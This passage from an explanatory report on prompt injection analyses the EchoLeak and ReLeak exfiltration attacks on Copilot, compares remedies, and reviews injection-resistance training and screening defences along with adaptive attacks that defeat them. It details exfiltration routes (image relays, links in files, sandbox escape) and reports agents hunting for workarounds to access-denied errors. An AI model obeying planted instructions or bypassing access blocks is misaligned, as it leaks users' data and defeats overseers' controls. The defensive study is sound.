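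Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so removing any one would have broken it. Microsoft gave the flaw an official identifier on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* says the flaw was fixed in early June, before the disclosure, and that customers had nothing to install. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, found no reports of active exploitation (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, 2026).

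### ReLeak

The EchoLeak team returned to Copilot after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks for Cato AI Labs in *ReLeak*. All three began as EchoLeak had, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering a normal question, but they differed in how the data left. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against injected text blocked none of them.

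The first used an image in the answer. The victim's browser loaded it automatically, and Bing passed the data on to an outside server. The Russian security journalist Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click. So whatever Microsoft changed in June, an attacker could still use a Bing service as a relay in the summer.

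In the second attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. In the tests, Microsoft's background processing of files stored in OneDrive and SharePoint followed the link one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A filter on the chat window would have had nothing to inspect by then.

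The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, these sandboxes have no network traffic in either direction. The researchers got past the restriction and had the code send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that customers build with two other Microsoft products can use the same interpreter, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

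Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. According to Faisal, Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the handling of generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The interpreter flaw therefore remained unfixed for four to seven weeks after Cato reported it, and the other two for roughly twelve to sixteen weeks. Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers.

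Cato's specialists also directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. A criminal group could use the same method, so a link notation that one engineer overlooked is likely to be found sooner than it would have been in 2025.

All five flaws are now closed, and Cato knows of no customer whom the ReLeak attacks affected, but customers can't easily check this for themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* illustrates this difficulty with ShadowLeak, a comparable flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The research agent, running on OpenAI's servers, visited the attacker's address itself, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. The saved-file and code attacks on Copilot also sent their data from the provider's side, so only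 the provider would have had a full record.

### What each remedy would have stopped

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the natural first defence, a fixed list of permitted destinations, failed because a permitted server acted as a relay. Varonis recommends checking such lists for any service that fetches an address supplied by someone else. Removing those services from the lists would have stopped the automatic leak in both cases, and probably in the first ReLeak attack too. The check is difficult when a list permits a large company's whole domain, because the domain may host many services that behave differently. Ana's employer could be stricter and display only images stored on a single server that it owns and that never contacts other servers.

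The browser enforces a content security policy's list of allowed sites, so the policy has no effect on files that a server processes or code that runs elsewhere. For those, the provider needs a similar list for outgoing traffic from its own machines. This list is easy to write for a program that makes previews, because it rarely needs the open internet, but much harder for Bing, which has to fetch pictures from all over the web.

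Removing active content means deleting links, images and scripts before the text reaches the program that would act on them. EchoLeak succeeded because the removal step looked only for known bad forms. It is safer to parse the answer with the same software that will display it, keep a few harmless forms such as bold type, lists and tables, and discard everything else, including unfamiliar notation. This step must run before the browser receives any part of the answer, and it must cover saved files as well as chat messages.

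Removing links means Ana loses the one to the travel policy, which she would need to check the hotel limit. Blocking every link would make wrong answers harder to notice, so a company has a safety reason to keep some.

Escaping keeps the text but takes away its special meaning. For instance, the software replaces the characters that a browser would read as the start of an image with codes that the browser shows as ordinary characters. Each destination has its own special characters, so text that is safe on a web page may still become a formula in a spreadsheet. Parameterised queries keep a database from treating values as commands, but they can't help if the model writes the command itself. An application can instead offer a few prepared queries and let the model fill in the values, or use a database account that can read only the rows Ana may see.

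With typed output, the model fills in a form and ordinary code builds the result. For Ana's question, the form might have a city from a fixed list, an amount in euros and the number of the retrieved document that supports the answer. The code then looks up that document's address and writes Ana's link to the policy, so the model never writes an address. This would have closed the image route in all three cases, and the saved-file route if the same code had built the files.

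Free-text fields in typed output still need escaping, and a field that accepts any web address brings back the original problem. The format guarantees only the type of each value, so €140 is a valid amount even though the limit is now €120. Assistants that write long reports or arbitrary code can't fit all their work into typed fields.

A sandbox without network access would have stopped the third ReLeak attack, and Microsoft believed it had one. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reported another failure that August, when researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs used a Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Developers should therefore test a sandbox's isolation by attacking it, and limit what they put inside. For example, code that adds up Ana's hotel bills needs the bills but not her mailbox. If the sandbox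 contains only the bills, an attacker can get only the bills when the isolation fails.

| Remedy | Image in an answer (EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak) | Link in a saved file (ReLeak) | Code in the interpreter (ReLeak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser content rule | Works if no permitted server relays requests | No effect | No effect |
| List of destinations for the provider's own servers | Works only if the relay obeys it | Works | Works if the code cannot get around it |
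| Removal of active content | Works if complete and finished before display | Works if it also covers files | No effect |
| Escaping | Works if finished before display | Works if the file keeps the address as plain text | No effect |
| Typed output with no field for addresses | Works | Works if code builds the file | No effect while the model can write any code |
| Sandbox without network access | No effect | Works if the file service runs inside one | Works if the isolation holds |

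No row works for all three columns without a condition, and those conditions have failed in practice. A company therefore needs a control for each program that receives the model's text. Tracking private data from its source to every destination would be a more general solution, but it has to begin long before the answer is displayed.

### Does every new ability add an exit?

Faisal concludes that every new capability gives data a new way out. Copilot's history partly supports this. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot couldn't send email on its own at the time of EchoLeak, so the attack had to rely on an image. By the summer of 2026, Copilot could also save files and run code, and the Cato team found a way to get data out through each.

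An ability that looks self-contained can have the same effect. Willison (2026) discusses Copilot Cowork, an agent that Microsoft allowed to send messages to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. When Ana opened a message from her assistant, her mail program could load outside images, and their addresses could carry data to an attacker. OneDrive can also create download links that work without a sign-in. An attacker who steals such a link can download the whole file, so the limit on how much text fits in an image address offers little protection.

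Still, Faisal states the lesson too broadly. Of the seven routes described here, counting ShadowLeak and Cowork, four used images, an ability Copilot had from the start of this sequence. Old routes reopened at least as often as new ones appeared. Some abilities, such as setting a word in bold or drawing a chart from numbers with the application's own code, create no such route. We also can't tell from seven published flaws how often a new ability is dangerous, because researchers look for flaws and rarely report features where they found none.

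The cases better fit a narrower rule: an ability gives data a new way to leave when using it makes some program contact an address that the model's text can influence. Developers can test for this before release by having the assistant write addresses on a server they control, in every format it can produce, and watching that server for requests. They should keep watching after the conversation ends, since the file attack took up to eight minutes. They should also repeat the test when a permitted service changes, because a harmless image host becomes a relay once it starts fetching outside addresses.

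Closing these exits does not prevent the first step of the attack, in which the assistant follows planted instructions. In January 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, Copilot followed instructions from an email its user had never opened, and Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". A planted instruction to quote the wrong hotel limit needs no link, file or code, so it would pass through every control in the table.

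## Can the model be trained to stay safe whatever it reads?

The emails used to attack Copilot worked because the model followed the instructions in them. Training is the only control that acts while the model reads, and the leading developers have used it to make their models much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report published with that model, gives a resistance rate of 99.79% against instructions planted in outside content. Other testers' attacks succeed more often than that figure suggests, and training cannot give a model up-to-date information about who is allowed to open a file.

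### Refusal training

Training changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next token. To teach refusal, a developer writes a policy on what the model should not help with, collects both harmful and harmless requests, and prepares a good answer to each. The model first learns to imitate those answers. It then writes its own answers to new requests, and people or another model score them against the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developer includes harmless requests because a model trained only on harmful ones could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

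A model's trained refusals can weaken when it receives documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), An, Zhang and Dredze asked 11 models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without retrieved passages. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers more often with the passages. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmless passages could have this effect too, so removing dangerous documents from the collection would not have solved the problem. A likely reason is that developers had done most of their refusal training on questions alone, and a question followed by several pages of text looks like a different task.

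All 11 models are now old, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones. OpenAI has since tested Astra on harmful requests in chats connected to other services, and found that it recognised harm better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But that test compared two models, not the same model with and without documents. A company can test the effect of documents itself by asking its assistant the same forbidden questions with retrieval on and off.

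### Ranking instructions by source

Refusal training doesn't cover most injections, because forwarding an email or filing a claim is harmless when Ana asks for it. So the model has to consider where a request comes from. In 2024 OpenAI introduced an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and finally tool results. Markers in the context show the model where each message begins and where it came from.

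In some training examples, the instructions are compatible. The trainers split a request for a short poem in Spanish, so that the standing instructions ask for Spanish and the user asks for a poem, and teach the model to satisfy both. For examples with conflicting instructions, they plant an instruction in a web page and teach the model to answer as if it were not there.

IH-Challenge, a later OpenAI dataset, uses reinforcement learning in which another model keeps writing new messages that try to override a higher-ranking instruction, and the model being trained earns a reward for resisting them. OpenAI reports that this raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.84 to 0.95 on a test of conflicts between standing instructions and the user. Where standing instructions conflicted with those of an application's developer, the score stayed at 0.86. Results on difficult science questions did not change,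 but the model's win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, apparently because it had become more obedient.

An instruction hierarchy does little to protect against false facts. A well-trained model ignores an instruction in the hotel's email to quote a limit of €410, but if the email falsely states that Ana's company has agreed a new limit of €410, there is no instruction to ignore. The model still needs information from tool results to give grounded answers. Nor can it ignore every instruction in a document, since Ana may ask it to follow the steps in the travel policy.

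### Training on simulated injections

The hierarchy defines the right behaviour, but the model also needs training on realistic attacks. For Gemini, Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information and placed them in realistic scenarios. It then fine-tuned the model (trained the finished model further on specialised examples) to ignore the injections and complete the user's request. SecurityWeek describes a test with an attacker that kept its most promising attempts and refined them. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

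Meta SecAlign, an open model from 2025, learned from preference pairs. To make one, the trainers take an ordinary task, such as summarising a hotel's email, and add an instruction to the email, such as "list the user's latest messages". They then write down two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer summarises the email, and the rejected answer lists the messages. A method called direct preference optimisation compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, it calculates

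*m* = log [P(*a*|*x*) / P₀(*a*|*x*)] − log [P(*b*|*x*) / P₀(*b*|*x*)],

where P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and P₀ is the frozen copy's probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = log (1 + e^(−β*m*)),

where β is a positive constant that limits how far the model drifts from the copy. At the start the two are identical, so *m* is zero. The loss falls when the summary becomes more likely than it was, and also when the list of messages becomes less likely. Imitation of good answers would achieve only the first of these directly. The pairs also make it less likely that the model obeys the attacker.

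Training pairs prepared in advance can't cover tricks that the trainers haven't thought of. OpenAI therefore built GPT-Red, a model rewarded for finding successful attacks, and trains its other models to withstand those attacks while still finishing the legitimate task. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A strong automated attacker can produce far more training material than people could write, but the trained model may end up best prepared for that attacker's style.

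### Injection rates in the system cards

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same, after repeated attempts | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
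| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

In the Claude figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the same model resisted every attack in a narrow coding task but often failed when it operated a screen as a person would. A company whose assistant clicks through web pages should not rely on a failure rate from a coding test.

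Planted text is also harder for a model to resist than a hostile user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and about 75 times as often on indirect ones. The article cautions that the percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

OpenAI's indirect test shows an 18-fold improvement from Sol to Astra, but it uses attacks from GPT-Red, and Astra was trained against the same kind of attacker. The success rate fell only about threefold when Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks selected from its own contests. Some of the difference comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one, but Astra may also have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks in general. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised.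 You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one of these contests, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. They had to hijack the assistant without the user noticing, and none of the models resisted every attack.

Anthropic's later results are favourable, with reservations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions, and that as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Resisting instructions in a stranger's email and refusing a harmful user are separate skills, so progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests more firmly, but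 it also refused more harmless ones.

### What a small rate means over many attempts

If each attack on Ana's assistant independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%.

An attacker can make 100 attempts by sending one email to each of 100 employees. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, the rate for Astra in OpenAI's test, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one would succeed. With around 330 attempts, that chance would reach 50%. A company that expected 10,000 attempts a year and wanted no more than a 1% chance of any success would need a rate of about one in a million per attempt, compared with about one in 480 for Astra.

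Real attempts are rarely independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured success rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The gap makes sense if some scenarios resisted every attempt while others gave way quickly. At the extreme, a 1% average could mean that the attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, so repeating it would leave the average at 1%. An adaptive attacker can do better than the formula predicts, and such attackers have beaten many trained defences.

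### FrontierBreach

In November 2026 the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a comparison that uses longer office tasks. The tasks are based on GDPval, a collection of professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor generalises attack methods it has found in real products and inserts them into the tasks' material. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without permission. PromptArmor then uses deterministic checks to decide whether the attack succeeded.

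| Model | Test cases in which the attack succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Across the 21 models in the original comparison, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to choose ones that work. It says it designed the benchmark because older attacks no longer succeed on the best models. The rates therefore apply to strong attacks, not the average hostile email. The order of models with similar rates is also uncertain, since the ranges for Astra and Fable 5.2 largely overlap.

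The larger differences are more useful. Astra failed about a quarter as often as Sol, which roughly matches Gray Swan's result, so the improvement is less likely to be a product of OpenAI's own tests. But newer versions are not always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, among the strongest models with downloadable weights, failed more often than Kimi K3. For a company that can't retrain a model, choosing a different one may reduce the risk more than any filter it could add, and costs little before the company builds the product.

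### Facts that training cannot supply

The model uses the same weights for Ana, for the payroll manager and for every other customer of the developer, and those weights contain no list of who may open which file. If Ana leaves the payroll team on Monday, her rights change in the company's directory that day, but the model stays the same. The software could write "Ana may not see salaries" into the context, and a model with good hierarchy training would usually comply. But the software already has the information it needs to leave the salary spreadsheet out of the context, which would work every time.

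Withdrawn documents raise the same problem. If the legal department revokes a draft contract this morning, training that ended in the spring can't reflect the change. Fine-tuning a model on the company's files would make the problem worse, because the contract's contents could then be in the weights, where permission settings don't apply.

A company can at least put its own rules in the standing instructions. OpenAI tested this on simulated workplace tasks designed to invite mistakes, with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Some runs included a policy that told the model when to pause and ask for approval. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% of tests to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Written rules clearly help a weaker model, but even the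 stronger one sometimes made a transaction that the policy should have stopped. If Ana's company requires a second approval above €500, ordinary code can check the amount.

Training can teach a model to use such facts when other software provides them. OpenAI trained Astra to set a more cautious limit on dangerous requests from users flagged as a possible high risk. Another system has to decide which users to flag.

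### Judgement where no rule applies

Suppose the access check blocks Ana's assistant from opening the payroll file. The assistant searches further and finds a copy in an old backup folder that someone shared with the whole company. The same check allows this copy because Ana technically has permission to open it. The check has followed its rules, so only the model can now prevent the disclosure, by treating the earlier block as covering the information and not just one file.

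OpenAI has tested this kind of restraint by giving models a task and then an obstacle, such as an access-denied error. Sol noticed the barrier and looked for a workaround in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on it. Most scenarios had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the surrounding controls, some of which would probably have stopped the workarounds. Still, 19% is far too high for a company to treat the model's restraint as an access control.

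The improvement is similar on the treacherous office tasks, which cover a wider range of accidents. Without the approval policy, Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of these tasks and Astra in 3.4%. Nobody could write a rule in advance for every pair of similar file names or every request with two possible meanings. OpenAI trains on many varied examples of how its principles apply, including examples of common sense for an agent, and hopes the judgement carries over to new situations.

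Training also helps protect products whose builders add no security of their own. A shop with one programmer gets the same resistance to planted text as a bank using the same model. That resistance applies whether the attacker wants to send data through an image, save a file or change the hotel limit in an answer. But these products also share the model's weaknesses. An email that hijacks one assistant may hijack others built on the same model, and when the model's developer replaces it, the shop's assistant can become safer or less safe without any change to the shop's code. Ana's company should therefore keep a set of injection tests based on its own tasks and run it whenever the model changes.

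## How well does screening text before the model reads it work?

A company that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can inspect, mark or rewrite text before the model reads it. These measures are inexpensive to run and stop many crude injections. Attackers who adapt to them usually get through, partly because a planted request can be worded exactly like a legitimate one.

### Checking the user's message is not enough

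A check on Ana's own message can catch direct attacks such as jailbreaks, but not an injection in the hotel's email, because her question about the Lisbon limit is innocent whatever the email contains. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's threat model for Gemini, in which the user's prompt is clean and the attack arrives with the data the model retrieves afterwards.

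The screen therefore has to check every wiki page, email and tool result, and run again after each tool call. Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, a task with five harmless texts has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

The screen, like the model, also needs to know where each text came from. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested a detector that accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled harmless tool results correctly instead of as "other", the detector's false-alarm rate on simulated customer-service tasks fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

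### Marking, repeating, detecting and rewriting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) introduced spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey any instructions inside it. The simplest version, delimiting, puts special symbols before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a chosen character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

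Hines and colleagues tested these versions on 1,000 documents containing planted instructions to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. The team advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too. They recommended encoding only for the most capable models, since weaker ones make mistakes when they decode the text.

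Sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool result, so that the last thing the model reads before it continues is Ana's question rather than the hotel's email. *RAISED* (2026) notes that this needs no training or second model but makes the context longer.

Both methods still depend on how the model responds to the text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any reversible marking, there is a possible model that responds to marked text exactly as another model responds to unmarked text. A marking scheme therefore provides security only to the extent that the model reliably treats marked text as intended.

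A detector is a separate classifier, often small, that scores each text for signs of injection. If it flags a text, the software either drops the text or stops the task and asks a person.

Rewriting is meant to remove injected instructions and keep the useful text. PromptArmor, a research defence that shares its name with the company behind *FrontierBreach*, uses a language model to find injected passages and then deletes them. The Sanitizer, from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), has a model rewrite each tool result without the suspicious content, using the user's request as a guide. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules, with no extra model call, to remove forged role labels, sentences that tell the assistant what to do, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. One of its rules looks for the attack template used in the benchmark it was tested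 on, which a real attacker has no reason to use.

The remaining method gives a model a hidden test. DataSentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes one of the same tool calls as the first, the instruction to make that call probably came from the tool results, not the user.

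### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published the broadest test of such defences against adaptive attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences from four families:

- **Prompting:** spotlighting, sandwiching, and RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt against jailbreaks.
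- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Hidden tests:** DataSentinel and MELON.

The automated attacks all followed the same loop. A program proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. One version used gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the model's output. Another trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The third was a search attack in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries for each scenario. The search also received the detector's confidence score when it was attacking a detector. Separately, more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

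The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. Against the marking and repeating defences, spotlighting and sandwiching, the team measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% for the search attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the rates against the jailbreak defences RPO and Circuit Breakers reached 98% and 100%.

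Hidden tests did little better. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% when the attacker did. Against DataSentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Scenarios the search attack broke | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
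|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The search figures are the share of scenarios in which at least one text worked within 800 queries, not the chance that a single hostile email succeeds. In the human contest, fewer than 1% of submissions beat GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, yet at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison with the search attack. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. Many people tried each scenario while the search ran only once, so the comparison favours the people.

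Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even against fixed attacks. The 1% rate came from adding it to Meta SecAlign, which had a rate of only 5% by itself. The experiment used delimiters, the version Hines and colleagues advised against, so it didn't directly test datamarking or encoding. However, many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. A stronger mark would make the text's origin clearer, but it wouldn't show whether that step was necessary.

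GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The search found a successful attack in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The team expected a larger budget to raise these rates.

### Later tests

Developers have since replaced all the models in that study. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) tested several of the same defences with DeepSeek V4 Flash. It took tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering personal apps, customer service and command-line work, and added 183 attacks. An attacker model revised each planted text for up to 12 rounds.

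| Defence | Attack success: personal apps | Customer service | Command line | Ordinary app tasks completed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% | 82.5% | none |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 73.6% | 9–22% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% | 80.4% | 9–14% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% | 77.1% | 4–6% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 78.0% | 11–19% |
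| MELON | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% | 65.1% | 66–73% |

The two simplest methods did at least as well as the more elaborate ones on most of these tests, and spotlighting only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. Attacks succeeded less often than in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but attackers had only 12 rounds here, compared with 800 queries there, so the defences haven't necessarily improved. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 than against DeepSeek, but still more than 20% of the time against each of the three.

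Rewriting has more encouraging results, though on an older model. With GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the Sanitizer stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. They then used a staged attack that started with known texts, moved to disguised ones, and ended with texts revised against the defence. This attack succeeded 30% of the time against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor. They suggest that rewriting the result depends less on spotting suspicious phrases than finding and deleting them does. The rewriting system used 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant.

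Detectors have improved too, but published scores are a poor guide to which one to buy. Liu ran 15 of them on realistic tool results and set each threshold to allow 1% false alarms. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on a benchmark that resembled its training data but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. At its default setting, it flagged a message confirming a password change, and its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. A newer detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text assistants read, caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections and all of those in the customer-service tasks, with almost no false alarms. *PIArena* (2026) likewise finds that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

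All the attacks in Liu's study were fixed in advance, so a determined attacker would do better. *Seven Cross-Domain Techniques for Prompt Injection Detection* (2026) reports a small test in which one detector caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks but none of 20 from an attacker who knew how it worked.

### When an attack looks like ordinary work

Suppose an email tells Ana's assistant that her manager has approved the Lisbon stay and that it should send the receipt to the accounts office. An honest colleague or a lying thief could write the same words, so a detector that reads only the email cannot tell which of them sent it. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in a similar way, because it was worded like a request to a human colleague.

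To design fair tests, Wang and colleagues had to decide which planted requests count as attacks. They judge each text by what its writer has the authority to decide. A job candidate may describe their own qualifications but may not tell the recruiter's assistant to hire them. A company may set the amount of a bill it sends, but a stranger may not change it by email. By this rule, the hotel can tell Ana's assistant what the room cost but not what her employer will reimburse.

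In the same study, attacks that altered an action the assistant was already going to take succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one. A changed amount on Ana's expense claim is harder to notice than an unexpected email, because filing the claim is part of her task.

Some planted text contains only a false claim and no instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that DataSentinel does not flag such text, because nothing in it interferes with the secret-key task. However, these claims don't always work. The paper cites an experiment in which comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

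### The argument from contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the usual aim of separating instructions from data does not address this problem. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what conditions it may pass. A salary can properly go from the payroll manager to the bank but should not go to Ana.

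Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same questions to an assistant's actions. In their view, an injection supplies a false answer to one of these questions, such as a claim that the user gave permission when they didn't. They argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests.

The proof compares two situations. In one, Ana's manager really has approved the payment. In the other, an attacker has made everything the assistant can observe look exactly the same. The assistant must therefore act with the same probability *p* in both. It wrongly refuses the real request with probability 1 − *p* and carries out the attack with probability *p*, and

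(1 − *p*) + *p* = 1.

Lowering one error raises the other by the same amount. More training or a better classifier can't help, because there is no difference between the two situations to detect.

Their experiments support part of this argument. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are weaker evidence against classifiers than they seem, because the claim of permission might be true and Meta built Prompt Guard to find explicit attempts to override instructions, which neither email contained.

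In a second, more worrying experiment, the user asked the assistant only to read and summarise email, and an attacker model tried to make it send a reply. Unrevised emails worked in 0.67% of cases. After up to 15 revisions in each of three runs, the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 96.7% of cases, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. A judge helped the attacker by reporting which part of the deception had worked, but the finished emails also worked on other models without further revision, succeeding 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

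The impossibility argument is sound, but it assumes the assistant can't tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that this depends on what the assistant can verify. If managers record approvals in the expense system, the software can check the record, which an email can't forge. It can also ask Ana. In the mail experiment, the company could have switched off the sending tool for a request to summarise, and no wording would have got around that. The proof also treats both errors alike, although a short delay to a real payment usually does much less harm than a payment to a thief.

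The word "always" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for a system that can check the facts that matter. But each check covers only certain claims. If Ana asks the assistant to "deal with" her inbox, it needs the sending tool, and it will have no official record for checking much of what her colleagues write.

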